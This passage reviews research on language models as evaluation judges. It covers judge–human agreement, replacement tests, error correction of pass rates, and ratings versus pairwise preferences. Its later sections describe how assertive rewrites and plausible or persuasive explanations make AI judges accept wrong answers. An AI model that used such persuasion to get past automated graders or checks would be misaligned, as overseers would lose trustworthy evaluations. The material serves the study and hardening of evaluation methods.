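In the study of 25 models mentioned above, the correlation between human and judge scores for one trait, guardedness, was 0.60 for single text samples and 0.78 for each model's average. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a larger gap between agreement on single comparisons and agreement on the overall ranking. Five language models judged about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between nine systems. Their median kappa with human votes was 0.217, but their median Kendall's tau for the ranking of the systems was 0.667.

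A tau of 0.667 still means the judge ordered six of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people. Two judges made only two such errors each, and the worst made 15, close to what random guessing would produce. A majority vote among the five judges did worse than either of the two best judges alone. With so few systems, a few reversals between closely matched ones can change tau a lot.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favor one system. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a case in text search where human judgments placed certain reference rankings above every ranking produced with a language model, and model judges completely reversed this order. More test questions would have made the wrong result look more certain. Anyone using a judge to compare systems should therefore check its ranking of systems against human ratings, and anyone using it to select individual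 rationales should check its agreement with human raters on individual items.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these statistics has a natural threshold at which a judge becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

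The researcher leaves out one rater and compares that person's scores, and the judge's, with the scores of the remaining raters. On each item, the judge earns a point if it is at least as close to the remaining raters as the person was, and the person earns a point on the same terms, so both can score. Let ρ_judge and ρ_rater be the shares of items on which each earns a point. The judge beats this rater if a statistical test supports

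ρ_judge > ρ_rater − ε.

The researcher then repeats this for every rater, correcting for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, a judge that earns a point on 70% of items could beat an expert who earns one on 85%, so passing doesn't mean the judge is as good as a person.

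In one of their ten datasets, six trained annotators rated features of skin lesions in photographs. The four models that could read images had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.67 to 0.73, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none. The models did well on color but poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A small difference in correlation can apparently decide whether a model beats the annotators, and one overall score can hide a visual feature that the judge assesses badly.

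The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha (α) changes. The judge passes if the test rules out an increase of 10% or more in disagreement, defined as 1 − α.

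They applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets, five of them image datasets. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 47%. No judge passed on Flickr8k-Expert, where experts rated how well captions described photographs, a task close to judging groundedness. The human alpha there was 0.87, and a judge could lower it by only 0.013 and still pass. Even the best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, lowered it to 0.85.

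On a set of small photographs with known labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. The test is less informative when people barely agree with each other. On two sets of preferences between generated images, the human alpha was 0.12, so a judge that passes has matched only a low level of agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

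Both tests compare the judge with people, so neither can reliably detect an error that the judge and the people both make, such as overlooking the disc drive in the console photograph.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can use a human check to correct the results. They need the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly good rationales that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of truly bad ones that it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge's pass rate combines correct and mistaken acceptances:

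observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of grounded rationales and rejects 70% of ungrounded ones. If half of a system's rationales are grounded, the judge will correctly accept 45% of all the rationales and mistakenly accept another 15%, for a pass rate of 60%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

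Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates to show that the bias changes direction. This judge overrates any system whose true rate is below 75% and underrates any system above it. A system whose rationales are grounded 30% of the time would get a pass rate of 48%, and one at 90% would get 84%, so a true gap of 60 points would shrink to 36.

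The correction increases the uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 rationales and passes 60%. The usual 95% interval, about 57% to 63%, excludes the true value of 50%. If the sensitivity and specificity come from 100 good and 100 bad rationales labeled by people, the interval after the correction is roughly 40% to 60%. But if those 200 were a random sample of the system's rationales, the human labels alone would have given an interval of about 43% to 57%. With a judge this weak, the correction is worthwhile mainly when researchers can reuse the error rates for many systems. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1.

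That paper also considers PPI++, an estimator that starts from the human pass rate on the labeled sample:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate on the labeled sample),

with λ chosen to reduce the variance. In the example above, it would narrow the margin of error from about 7 points with human labels alone to about 6. It requires human labels for each system, which the first formula doesn't.

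Small error rates matter most when the verdict is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, it correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a judge called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be about 2%, because it would mislabel roughly 3% of the dissimilar pairs as similar.

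Reusing the error rates assumes they are the same for every system, which may well be false for rationales. Suppose the judge above rejects 70% of system A's ungrounded rationales but only 50% of system B's, because B writes more convincingly. If 50% of A's rationales and 45% of B's are grounded, the judge passes 60% of A's and 68% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 63% for B, which widens B's false lead. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system they compare.

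## Ratings and preferences compared by experiment

Chen and colleagues made the first large comparison of ratings and pairwise preferences from judges that could see the images. Six of the researchers supplied the human labels, working independently and under instructions to ignore the length and position of the responses. The best judge was GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. Its ratings had an average Pearson correlation of 0.490 with the human ratings across the 14 datasets. In the pairwise test, it matched the human preference on 63.6% of pairs with ties included and 77.3% with ties left out.

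Correlations make the ratings look worse than they were. A correlation of 0.490 is equivalent to ordering about 66% of pairs correctly. The table converts the correlations for five of the judges in the same way.

| Judge | Correlation of ratings | Converted to correct order | Accuracy on pairs, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 66% | 77% |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 60% | 62% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.225 | 57% | 50% |
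| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 55% | 64% |

GPT-4V's advantage on pairs over ratings shrinks to 11 points, Gemini's nearly disappears, and LLaVA-1.5-13B does worse on pairs than its ratings imply. Even this comparison probably favors the preferences, because leaving out ties removes the closest pairs, while the figures converted from ratings include close pairs. The researchers also used different responses for the two tests. In a separate check, people who saw the judge's verdicts agreed with 70% of GPT-4V's ratings and 79% of its preferences.

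Clustered scores explain some of the low correlations. Gemini gave most responses about a 4 and rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the LLaVA models did much the same. GPT-4V spread its scores more like the human raters did.

Chen and colleagues also repeated each judgment six times. GPT-4V gave the same verdict in more than half of the runs for 61% of its ratings and 68% of its preferences. This small difference is little evidence that its preferences were steadier, because chance agreement is also higher for preferences. A judge that picked at random would give a majority verdict for about 30% of preferences with ties allowed, but only about 8% of ratings from 1 to 5. Gemini gave a majority verdict for 55% of its preferences but only 5% of its ratings. The figure for ratings is oddly low for a judge that mostly gave 4s, so it may reflect some other problem.

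The judges normally wrote a single analysis before their verdict. When Chen and colleagues added three reasoning steps about the image and the instruction, the correlation between GPT-4V's ratings and human ratings on ten datasets fell from 0.557 to 0.299, and its accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8%. The drop in correlation is equivalent to a fall in pairwise accuracy from 69% to 60%, so ratings and preferences lost about the same amount. The extra steps did reduce hallucinations in the judge's analysis. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the judge still misread the image, or answered the question wrongly itself, the extra reasoning carried the mistake into the verdict.

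### Newer judges that see the image

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges much newer than GPT-4V, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on written answers about images. They started from 600 questions with good answers and had a model alter each answer in specific ways, for example by saying a book was on top of a table instead of under it. People then checked the altered answers and separated real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases. A good judge should penalize only the errors.

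The judges were clearly better at catching errors with pairwise preferences than with ratings. Depending on the judge and the prompt, the rating stayed the same for 25–48% of the answers with a real error. In the pairwise format, the judges failed to pick the original over the faulty version in 12–23% of cases. The criterion for ratings was lenient, since any change in the score, even an increase, counted as noticing the error.

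Ratings handled harmless changes better than pairwise preferences did, though not well. Ratings stayed the same in 26–50% of cases, while the pairwise judges treated the two versions as equal in at most 23%. With the simplest prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer in 87% of pairs with a real error, but it also declared a winner in at least 85% of pairs without one. This judge's preference is therefore good evidence of which answer contains an error if we already know that one does, but almost no evidence that there is an error.

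Rating several criteria separately reduced the share of missed errors from 32–44% to 25–33%, but a general rubric without separate criteria did not help. More reasoning effort improved the ratings but generally made the pairwise comparisons worse, so Chen and colleagues' warning about extra reasoning may still apply to preferences. Khan and colleagues measured whether judges caught planted errors, not whether they agreed with human raters, and many of the answers were descriptions rather than rationales. Their study is still the most relevant of these experiments for rationales about images, because the judges are recent models and were given the image.

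Preferences also did better in *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two formats for judging generated and edited images. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, switching from ratings to preferences raised agreement with human choices from 49.1% to 60.5% on a set of generated images and from 58.3% to 83.7% on a set of edited ones. Preferences were also more repeatable. Over five runs on the edited images, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for preferences and 0.58 for ratings, even after the researchers converted the ratings to preferences so that both had the same possible outcomes.

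The main result of *GenArena* is less convincing. A ranking of seven image-editing models correlated with human votes at 0.86 when the researchers built it from preferences and at 0.36 when they built it from ratings. But the preferences came from Qwen3-VL-8B and the ratings from GPT-4.1, and the researchers copied most of the average ratings from other papers. Seven models are also very few for a rank correlation.

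When Li and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B declare a tie, it did so for nearly 40% of the pairs in which people had a clear favorite, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. Forcing it to choose raised its accuracy to 83.9%. Khan and colleagues' judges made the opposite error and declared winners between equally good answers. Whether forcing a choice helps therefore depends on how many pairs have a real winner.

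### Small open models and charts

In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Laskar, Islam and colleagues had 13 open models with at most 9 billion parameters judge answers and captions about charts, with the chart in the prompt. Their results show that a model can be good at preferences and bad at ratings, or the reverse. On captions that describe how a chart is constructed, LLaVA-Next agreed with 75.1% of the reference preferences, but its ratings were off by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Qwen2-VL-7B agreed with 57.6% of the preferences, but its ratings were off by 0.6 points. The results don't show which format was better, because the researchers measured preferences by accuracy and ratings by average distance from a reference rating.

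LLaVA-Next's preferences are less impressive than they look. Across the datasets, its verdict changed in 77% of pairs when the researchers swapped the two answers, which limits its accuracy over both orders to about 62%. An agreement of 75% must therefore depend heavily on the order in which the answers appeared.

The reference labels are also a weak standard. They came from GPT-4o and from LLaVA-Critic-70B, a model trained as a judge. When two of the authors rated 100 responses, their ratings differed by an average of 0.93 points from GPT-4o's and 0.81 from LLaVA-Critic-70B's. The best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, was within about 0.6 points of these references, closer than the people were, perhaps partly because it belongs to the same family as LLaVA-Critic-70B. The human check covered only ratings, so there is no evidence that people would agree with the reference preferences.

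### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

The main evidence against preferences comes from work on text. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether features irrelevant to the criterion distract judges. They used four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion.

In the first experiment, each judge compared pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and ran the judge again. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the direct preferences. When the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 7 and the higher score won, the rewrite reversed only 9% of verdicts. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

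These reversals are not necessarily errors, because the researchers compared each verdict with the judge's own earlier verdict, not with a human one, and some readers may prefer a more confident or elaborate answer. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so rewording of any kind could account for part of the 35%.

The second experiment used a firmer standard, whether an answer followed three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. The researchers told the judges to consider nothing else, and paired answers that followed all three instructions but differed in style, so the right verdict was always a tie. The judges gave both answers the same rating in 85–93% of the pairs but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, although the judging prompt offered that option.

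Coarse ratings may resist distraction partly because they seldom separate answers. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have a flip rate of zero and would correctly score every tie. Rounding can also hide most of a judge's bias in its ratings, even if the judge is equally biased in direct comparisons. Suppose a judge rounds its impression of an answer to the nearest whole number, and an assertive tone adds 0.3 points to that impression. If two answers are otherwise equal, the tone will raise the assertive answer's score about 30% of the time, but it will decide a direct comparison every time.

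Rounding hides differences in the same way. If one answer is truly 0.3 points better than another, a judge with no bias or noise will give them the same whole-number score 70% of the time. Breaking those ties at random would get the order right in 65% of all cases, while a direct comparison would always get it right.

A third experiment answers part of the objection. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. The judge usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other broke more instructions, so the ratings were fine enough to separate them. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons, mainly for answers that broke one or two instructions, but stayed about the same with ratings. Tone evidently had more influence when the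 judge saw the answers side by side, since an equal effect in both formats should have reversed verdicts in both.

The researchers ranked six chatbots and made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. Those three then rose sharply in a leaderboard built from pairwise preferences, but much less in one built from ratings.

### Ordinary pairs and adversarial ones

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that whether ratings or pairwise preferences work better depends on the pairs being judged. They tested text judges on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot answers, and on LLMBar-Adversarial, 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks polished but does not follow the instruction. They also tested PREPAIR, a hybrid in which the judge first analyzes each answer separately and then compares the two using both analyses. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that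 matched the human label.

| Judge | Adversarial: ratings / preferences / PREPAIR | Ordinary: ratings / preferences / PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 / 36.1 / 54.2 | 51.6 / 60.7 / 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 / 68.0 / 78.1 | 61.7 / 67.2 / 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 / 77.7 / 80.9 | 54.6 / 67.9 / 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 85.9 / 86.2 | 52.3 / 69.4 / 69.5 |

For all four judges, ratings did better than pairwise preferences on the adversarial pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. The gap on the adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but two for GPT-4o, so comparing such pairs directly seems to mislead weak judges much more than strong ones, at least on text. A strong text model might still judge photographs poorly, so these results don't show how well current models would judge a polished rationale that misdescribes the image.

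The large gap on ordinary pairs is partly due to ties. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues compared the judges' written whole-number scores, which often tie. On another set of ordinary pairs, each with a winner, they used expected scores computed from the token probabilities. GPT-4o was right on 90.2% of those pairs using ratings and 93.9% using preferences, a gap of under four points, compared with 17 on MT-Bench. The smaller gap fits the rounding argument, but these pairs were different and evidently easier, so we can't attribute the whole change to the finer scores.

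The judges often identified the flaw in the worse answer but still chose that answer. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong preferences and found that 64 described the flaw correctly. In one example, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed applications in transport, medicine and finance. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the vacuum cleaner a good example but preferred the list for its breadth. When it analyzed the answers separately, it criticized the list for giving more than one example and chose the vacuum cleaner.

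### Winners when ratings barely differ

Judges also pick winners when their ratings show almost no difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of text responses, chosen so that both were good. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and rated every response 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from that pair's majority verdict. The rate was only 4–6% for the typical pair, but it exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs.

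The average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison can create false certainty, because the judge picks a winner even when its ratings barely differ. That is possible, but the judge may also have detected small real differences in direct comparison that its ratings missed. For about a third of the pairs, the judge gave the same verdict all 50 times even though the order of the responses varied at random, which is hard to explain as noise. Without human labels for these pairs, we can't tell which explanation is right.

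The ratings were no steadier, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across repeated ratings of the same response. If the scores are treated as continuous, two responses that truly differ by 0.36 points would be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time after one rating each. For a true difference of 0.19 points, this rises to about 40%. Yagubyan's average ratings look precise because each combines 50 runs, which few researchers would pay for. A majority vote over repeated comparisons also helps, but it took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

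Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found no clear difference between ratings and pairwise preferences when the judge could handle both. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had answered survey questions about how well the conversation went. Qwen3.5-27B read the transcripts and either rated each conversation from 0 to 10 or compared two of them.

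The researchers first paired the most successful conversations with the least successful ones. Qwen's ratings put 90.3% of these pairs in the correct order, and its direct comparisons were correct for 91.0%. On a more general set of pairs, the figures were 62.8% and 64.8%. Accuracy therefore depended far more on how much the conversations differed in quality than on whether Qwen rated or compared them. These results are not very impressive, because always choosing the longer transcript was correct for 83.2% of the first set and 61.3% of the second.

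Other judges did much worse at direct comparison. Phi-4-Multimodal's ratings, based on the audio, put 93.6% of the easy pairs in the right order, but its direct comparisons were at chance because it chose the first conversation about 90% of the time. The conversations lasted 25 minutes or more, so comparing two of them required a very long prompt. A prompt with two rationales about one photograph is much shorter, so the same failure may not occur there.

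### The format of the human labels

Differences in how the human labels were collected may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. For *GenArena* and MT-Bench, people compared pairs, and the judges' preferences matched people's choices better than the judges' ratings did. Züfle and colleagues instead worked out the correct order from survey answers about single conversations, and the judges' preferences had no clear advantage over their ratings.

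*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) also converted human ratings into preferences. It had twelve open models judge replies to hateful posts, and compared each model's direct preferences with preferences derived from its ratings. Agreement with humans was low in both formats, but clearly higher with derived preferences for some models. On whether replies to the same post argued coherently against it, Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.35 with derived preferences and 0.25 with direct ones. With examples in the prompt, Mixtral 8×7B had a kappa of 0.34 with derived preferences and 0.07 with direct ones.

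This test favored ratings because the experts had scored each reply separately on a short scale, which made about half of the pairs in the coherence test ties. A judge that also gives whole-number scores will produce many ties too. A judge that compares the replies directly may find a real difference that the experts' scores were too coarse to record, and the test would count that as an error. *MDSEval* (2025), which evaluates summaries of conversations that include images, also derived its human preferences from average scores, and found that multimodal judges generally matched them poorly.

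The type of human label doesn't fully explain the results. Ratings did better on Jeong and colleagues' adversarial pairs even though those pairs have preference labels. Those labels follow from whether an answer obeyed the instruction, so they depend less on how people were asked. A researcher who wants to know which of two rationales people would choose needs labels from people who saw both, while one who wants to predict how people would score a single rationale needs human scores given to each rationale separately.

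### Matching the format to the pair and the purpose

Most of these results are consistent with each other once we account for how much the rationales differ and in what way. If one rationale correctly identifies the smallest console and the other gets the sizes backwards, a judge that can detect the difference should rank them correctly using either ratings or a direct comparison. If both are accurate and one is slightly more complete, whole-number ratings will often tie, and a direct comparison is more likely to identify the better one. If the less accurate rationale is also more confident or elaborate, a direct comparison gives those qualities more opportunity to distract the judge.

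The choice between ratings and preferences also depends on the purpose. Preferences suit ranking two similar systems, where small differences matter, provided that neither system has a consistent advantage in style. Selecting training data requires a pass mark, and therefore ratings. Ratings can miss errors, though. Khan and colleagues found that even the best combination of judge and prompt left the score unchanged for about a quarter of the answers with a real error.

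Some multimodal benchmarks already use ratings for some criteria and pairwise comparisons for others. *Creation-MMBench* (2025), which tests creative writing about images, uses pairwise comparison for overall quality and a separate score out of 10 for factual agreement with the image. *MDSEval* compares summaries on every criterion except faithfulness, which its judges rate for each summary alone. The same division makes sense for rationales, because a judge can check a factual claim, such as whether a console has a disc drive, without seeing another rationale, but can recognize a clear explanation more easily next to a less clear one.

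### Hybrid protocols

PREPAIR is the best tested of the hybrids. Compared with direct comparison, it raised accuracy on adversarial pairs by 18 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 points for GPT-4o mini, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by about three points for both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. It therefore looks most useful when the judge is weak or when one of the two responses may be misleading.

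The judge has to analyze each answer in a separate prompt. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo analyze each answer in a single prompt containing both, its accuracy on adversarial pairs was 37.6%, barely above direct comparison and far below PREPAIR's 54.2%. This casts some doubt on a hybrid that needs less computation, in which the judge receives both answers together and scores each one. Wang and colleagues, who averaged text judges' probabilities over both orders, used such a prompt with scores from 1 to 9. The scores indicate the size of the difference between the answers as judged by the model, but each answer can still influence the other's score.

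Giving the judge a good reference answer while it rates a single response is another compromise, because the judge again has something to compare the response with. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges with a reference gave a perfect score to 15–22% of the answers with a real error. This is close to the failure rate for preferences, though the measures differ. The reference was identical to the faulty answer apart from the error, which made the task unusually easy. With a reworded reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%. Few researchers will have a reference rationale for every image.

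Training can also make a judge's ratings and preferences more consistent with each other. *FairJudge* (2026) describes conflicts between the two as a common failure of existing judges. Its trained judge contradicted itself much less than the alternatives, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Jeong and colleagues tested PREPAIR only on text. With images, the separate analysis would let the judge check each rationale against the photograph before a more polished one could distract it. But it is also an extra reasoning step, and Chen and colleagues found that such steps could carry a judge's misreading of the image into its verdict. A test on rationales would need pairs in which the better-written one contains a visual error, along with ordinary pairs to measure any loss of accuracy from the extra step. The added computation would be modest when comparing many rationales, since the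 judge can reuse each analysis. Ten rationales about one image would need ten analyses for all 45 comparisons.

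## When a plausible explanation outweighs the image

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a well-written explanation sways judges that have the image. Each of the 14 judges saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers then repeated the test with an explanation attached and everything else unchanged. An explanation can't change whether the answer matches the image, so a judge that relied on the image would rarely change its verdict.

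### The same answer with and without an explanation

Cai and colleagues' benchmark, JUPE, has a main set of 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures chosen to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. It also wrote the explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. For a "plain" explanation, it received the image, the question and the answer, and had to explain why this was the answer without inventing visual details. The chain-of-thought version was the reasoning it had written while producing the answer. The judges had no reference answer and chose from "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". The first two counted as rejections.

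On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw a plain explanation, and 28.6% when they saw a chain of thought. Even 42.4% is poor, partly because the questions were hard enough that the judges themselves answered only 52% of them correctly.

The explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers, 12–13% instead of 23.3%. This nearly offset the drop in wrong answers caught, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice a problem. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

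The pass rate changes much more. Only 47% of the answers were correct, but the averages above imply that the judges accepted about 67% of them without explanations and 79% with chains of thought. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the 79% with error rates measured on answers without explanations would give an impossible 114% as the true share of correct answers. Correcting a judge's pass rate on explained answers therefore requires error rates measured on answers with explanations.

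Even when a judge had rated an answer "definitely incorrect" with no explanation attached, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added.

Deliberate persuasion was no more effective. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the chains of thought with 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and expert endorsement, and the judges rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. A coherent case for the answer seems to be enough to persuade the judges. There was no comparable test on people, so we don't know whether human raters would have resisted better.

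### Readiness to accept and ability to discriminate

A judge that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or readier to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, distinguishes these two possibilities. It assumes that the judge estimates how likely each answer is to be correct and accepts the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Correct answers get higher estimates on average, but the estimates are noisy, and those for correct and wrong answers overlap.

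Let CRR be the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and IRR the incorrect rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)],

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The first quantity, d', is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. A judge with a d' of 0 can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the judge leans toward accepting.

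When it saw no explanation, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers and 6.1% of the correct ones. The z values are −0.24 and −1.55, so d' is 1.31 and c is −0.89. With chains of thought, it rejected 30.2% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones. The z values are −0.52 and −1.80, so d' is 1.28 and c is −1.16. Its ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones hardly changed, but it became more willing to accept both. Because it was already too lenient, its accuracy fell by about four points.

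The table shows the same comparison for several judges, with rejection rates before and after the chain of thought.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% → 30.2% | 6.1% → 3.6% | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 63.5% | 9.5% → 13.1% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 9.5% → 8.3% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
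| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 34.4% | 22.6% → 21.4% | +0.07 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% → 12.5% | 20.7% → 2.4% | −1.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% → 32.3% | 33.3% → 9.5% | −0.55 | +0.66 |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% → 28.6% | 23.3% → 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |

The shift toward acceptance is well established. It appeared in 12 of the 14 judges, and the 95% interval for the average excludes zero. The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weaker. With plain explanations, the interval for the average change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Because the average d' without explanations was only about 0.6, these data are consistent with a fairly large change in either direction.

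A lower c can result either from the judge relaxing its standards or from an explanation making every answer seem somewhat more likely to be correct while the threshold stays the same. Both affect the pass rate in the same way, but the difference matters when the judge compares two answers.

### Generic and mismatched explanations

Extra text has to support the particular answer to make a judge more lenient. Cai and colleagues tested this by attaching a generic paragraph that would fit any picture, about examining the image carefully and weighing its "key visual elements". The judges became slightly stricter, with an average change in c of +0.08.

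They also attached chains of thought from other questions in the same domain, so a chart might come with reasoning about a different chart. All 14 judges became stricter, with an average change in c of +0.95. The judges rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers, but also 54.0% of the correct ones. They were asked only whether the final answer was correct, but the quality of the explanation evidently affected their verdicts too. Rejecting these correct answers would have been right if the task had been to grade the explanations.

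Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold shifted slightly toward rejection, by about the same amount for plausible and generic explanations. It also reacted least to mismatched explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna's resistance is less impressive because it discriminated very poorly without explanations (d' of about 0.17). Its discrimination improved when the answer came with any text except text about a different question.

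Gemini 3.1 Pro's settings may explain some of its resistance. The researchers set each commercial model to the lowest level of reasoning that its interface offered, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models. The same models might resist better with more reasoning, and the results provide little evidence about judges that reason about the image at length before answering.

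### Other scales, questions and formats

Changing the rating scale made little difference. The test was repeated on six open models with numeric scales of 0–1, 0–3 and 0–10. On the 0–10 scale, the average rating of wrong answers rose from 6.7 without an explanation to 8.2 with a chain of thought. The average for correct answers rose less, from 8.2 to 9.2, so the gap shrank from 1.5 points to 1.0.

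Having these six judges write out their reasoning before the verdict didn't solve the problem. On the four-label scale, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised its rating slightly less than when the judges gave their verdict directly, but only because the ratings started higher. Wrong answers with a plain explanation were rated at 73% of the maximum, compared with 70% when the judges gave their verdict directly.

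Explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20–23% of the scale when the judge received the explanation and answer as a single response, compared with about 14% when the prompt presented them separately. This matters because models usually produce their reasoning and answer as one text, and many judging prompts include that text unchanged.

The results also held for explanations by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and for a new set of questions about locating objects in everyday scenes. On the new set, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, rejections fell to 50.3%. The box showed only where the wrongly chosen object was, although it looked like visual evidence.

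Plausible explanations misled judges less often when the judges knew the answer, but still misled them sometimes. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini make up wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves and rejected 84% of the made-up answers. When the made-up answers came with persuasive explanations, the judges rejected about 77%.

These are all verdicts on the answer. A judge that has to check each claim in a rationale against the image has a different task and may look at the image more carefully. When five judges in one small test had to consider correctness, visual grounding and the quality of the explanation together, plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points instead of 12.8. But the judges still returned only a verdict on the answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they detect false claims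 in the explanation.

### Cautious instructions and solving first

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten judges. With no addition, these judges rejected 24.4% of wrong answers with persuasive explanations, compared with 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative in accepting an answer raised the rejection rate with persuasive explanations to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, barely helped, and asking them to summarize it first didn't help on average.

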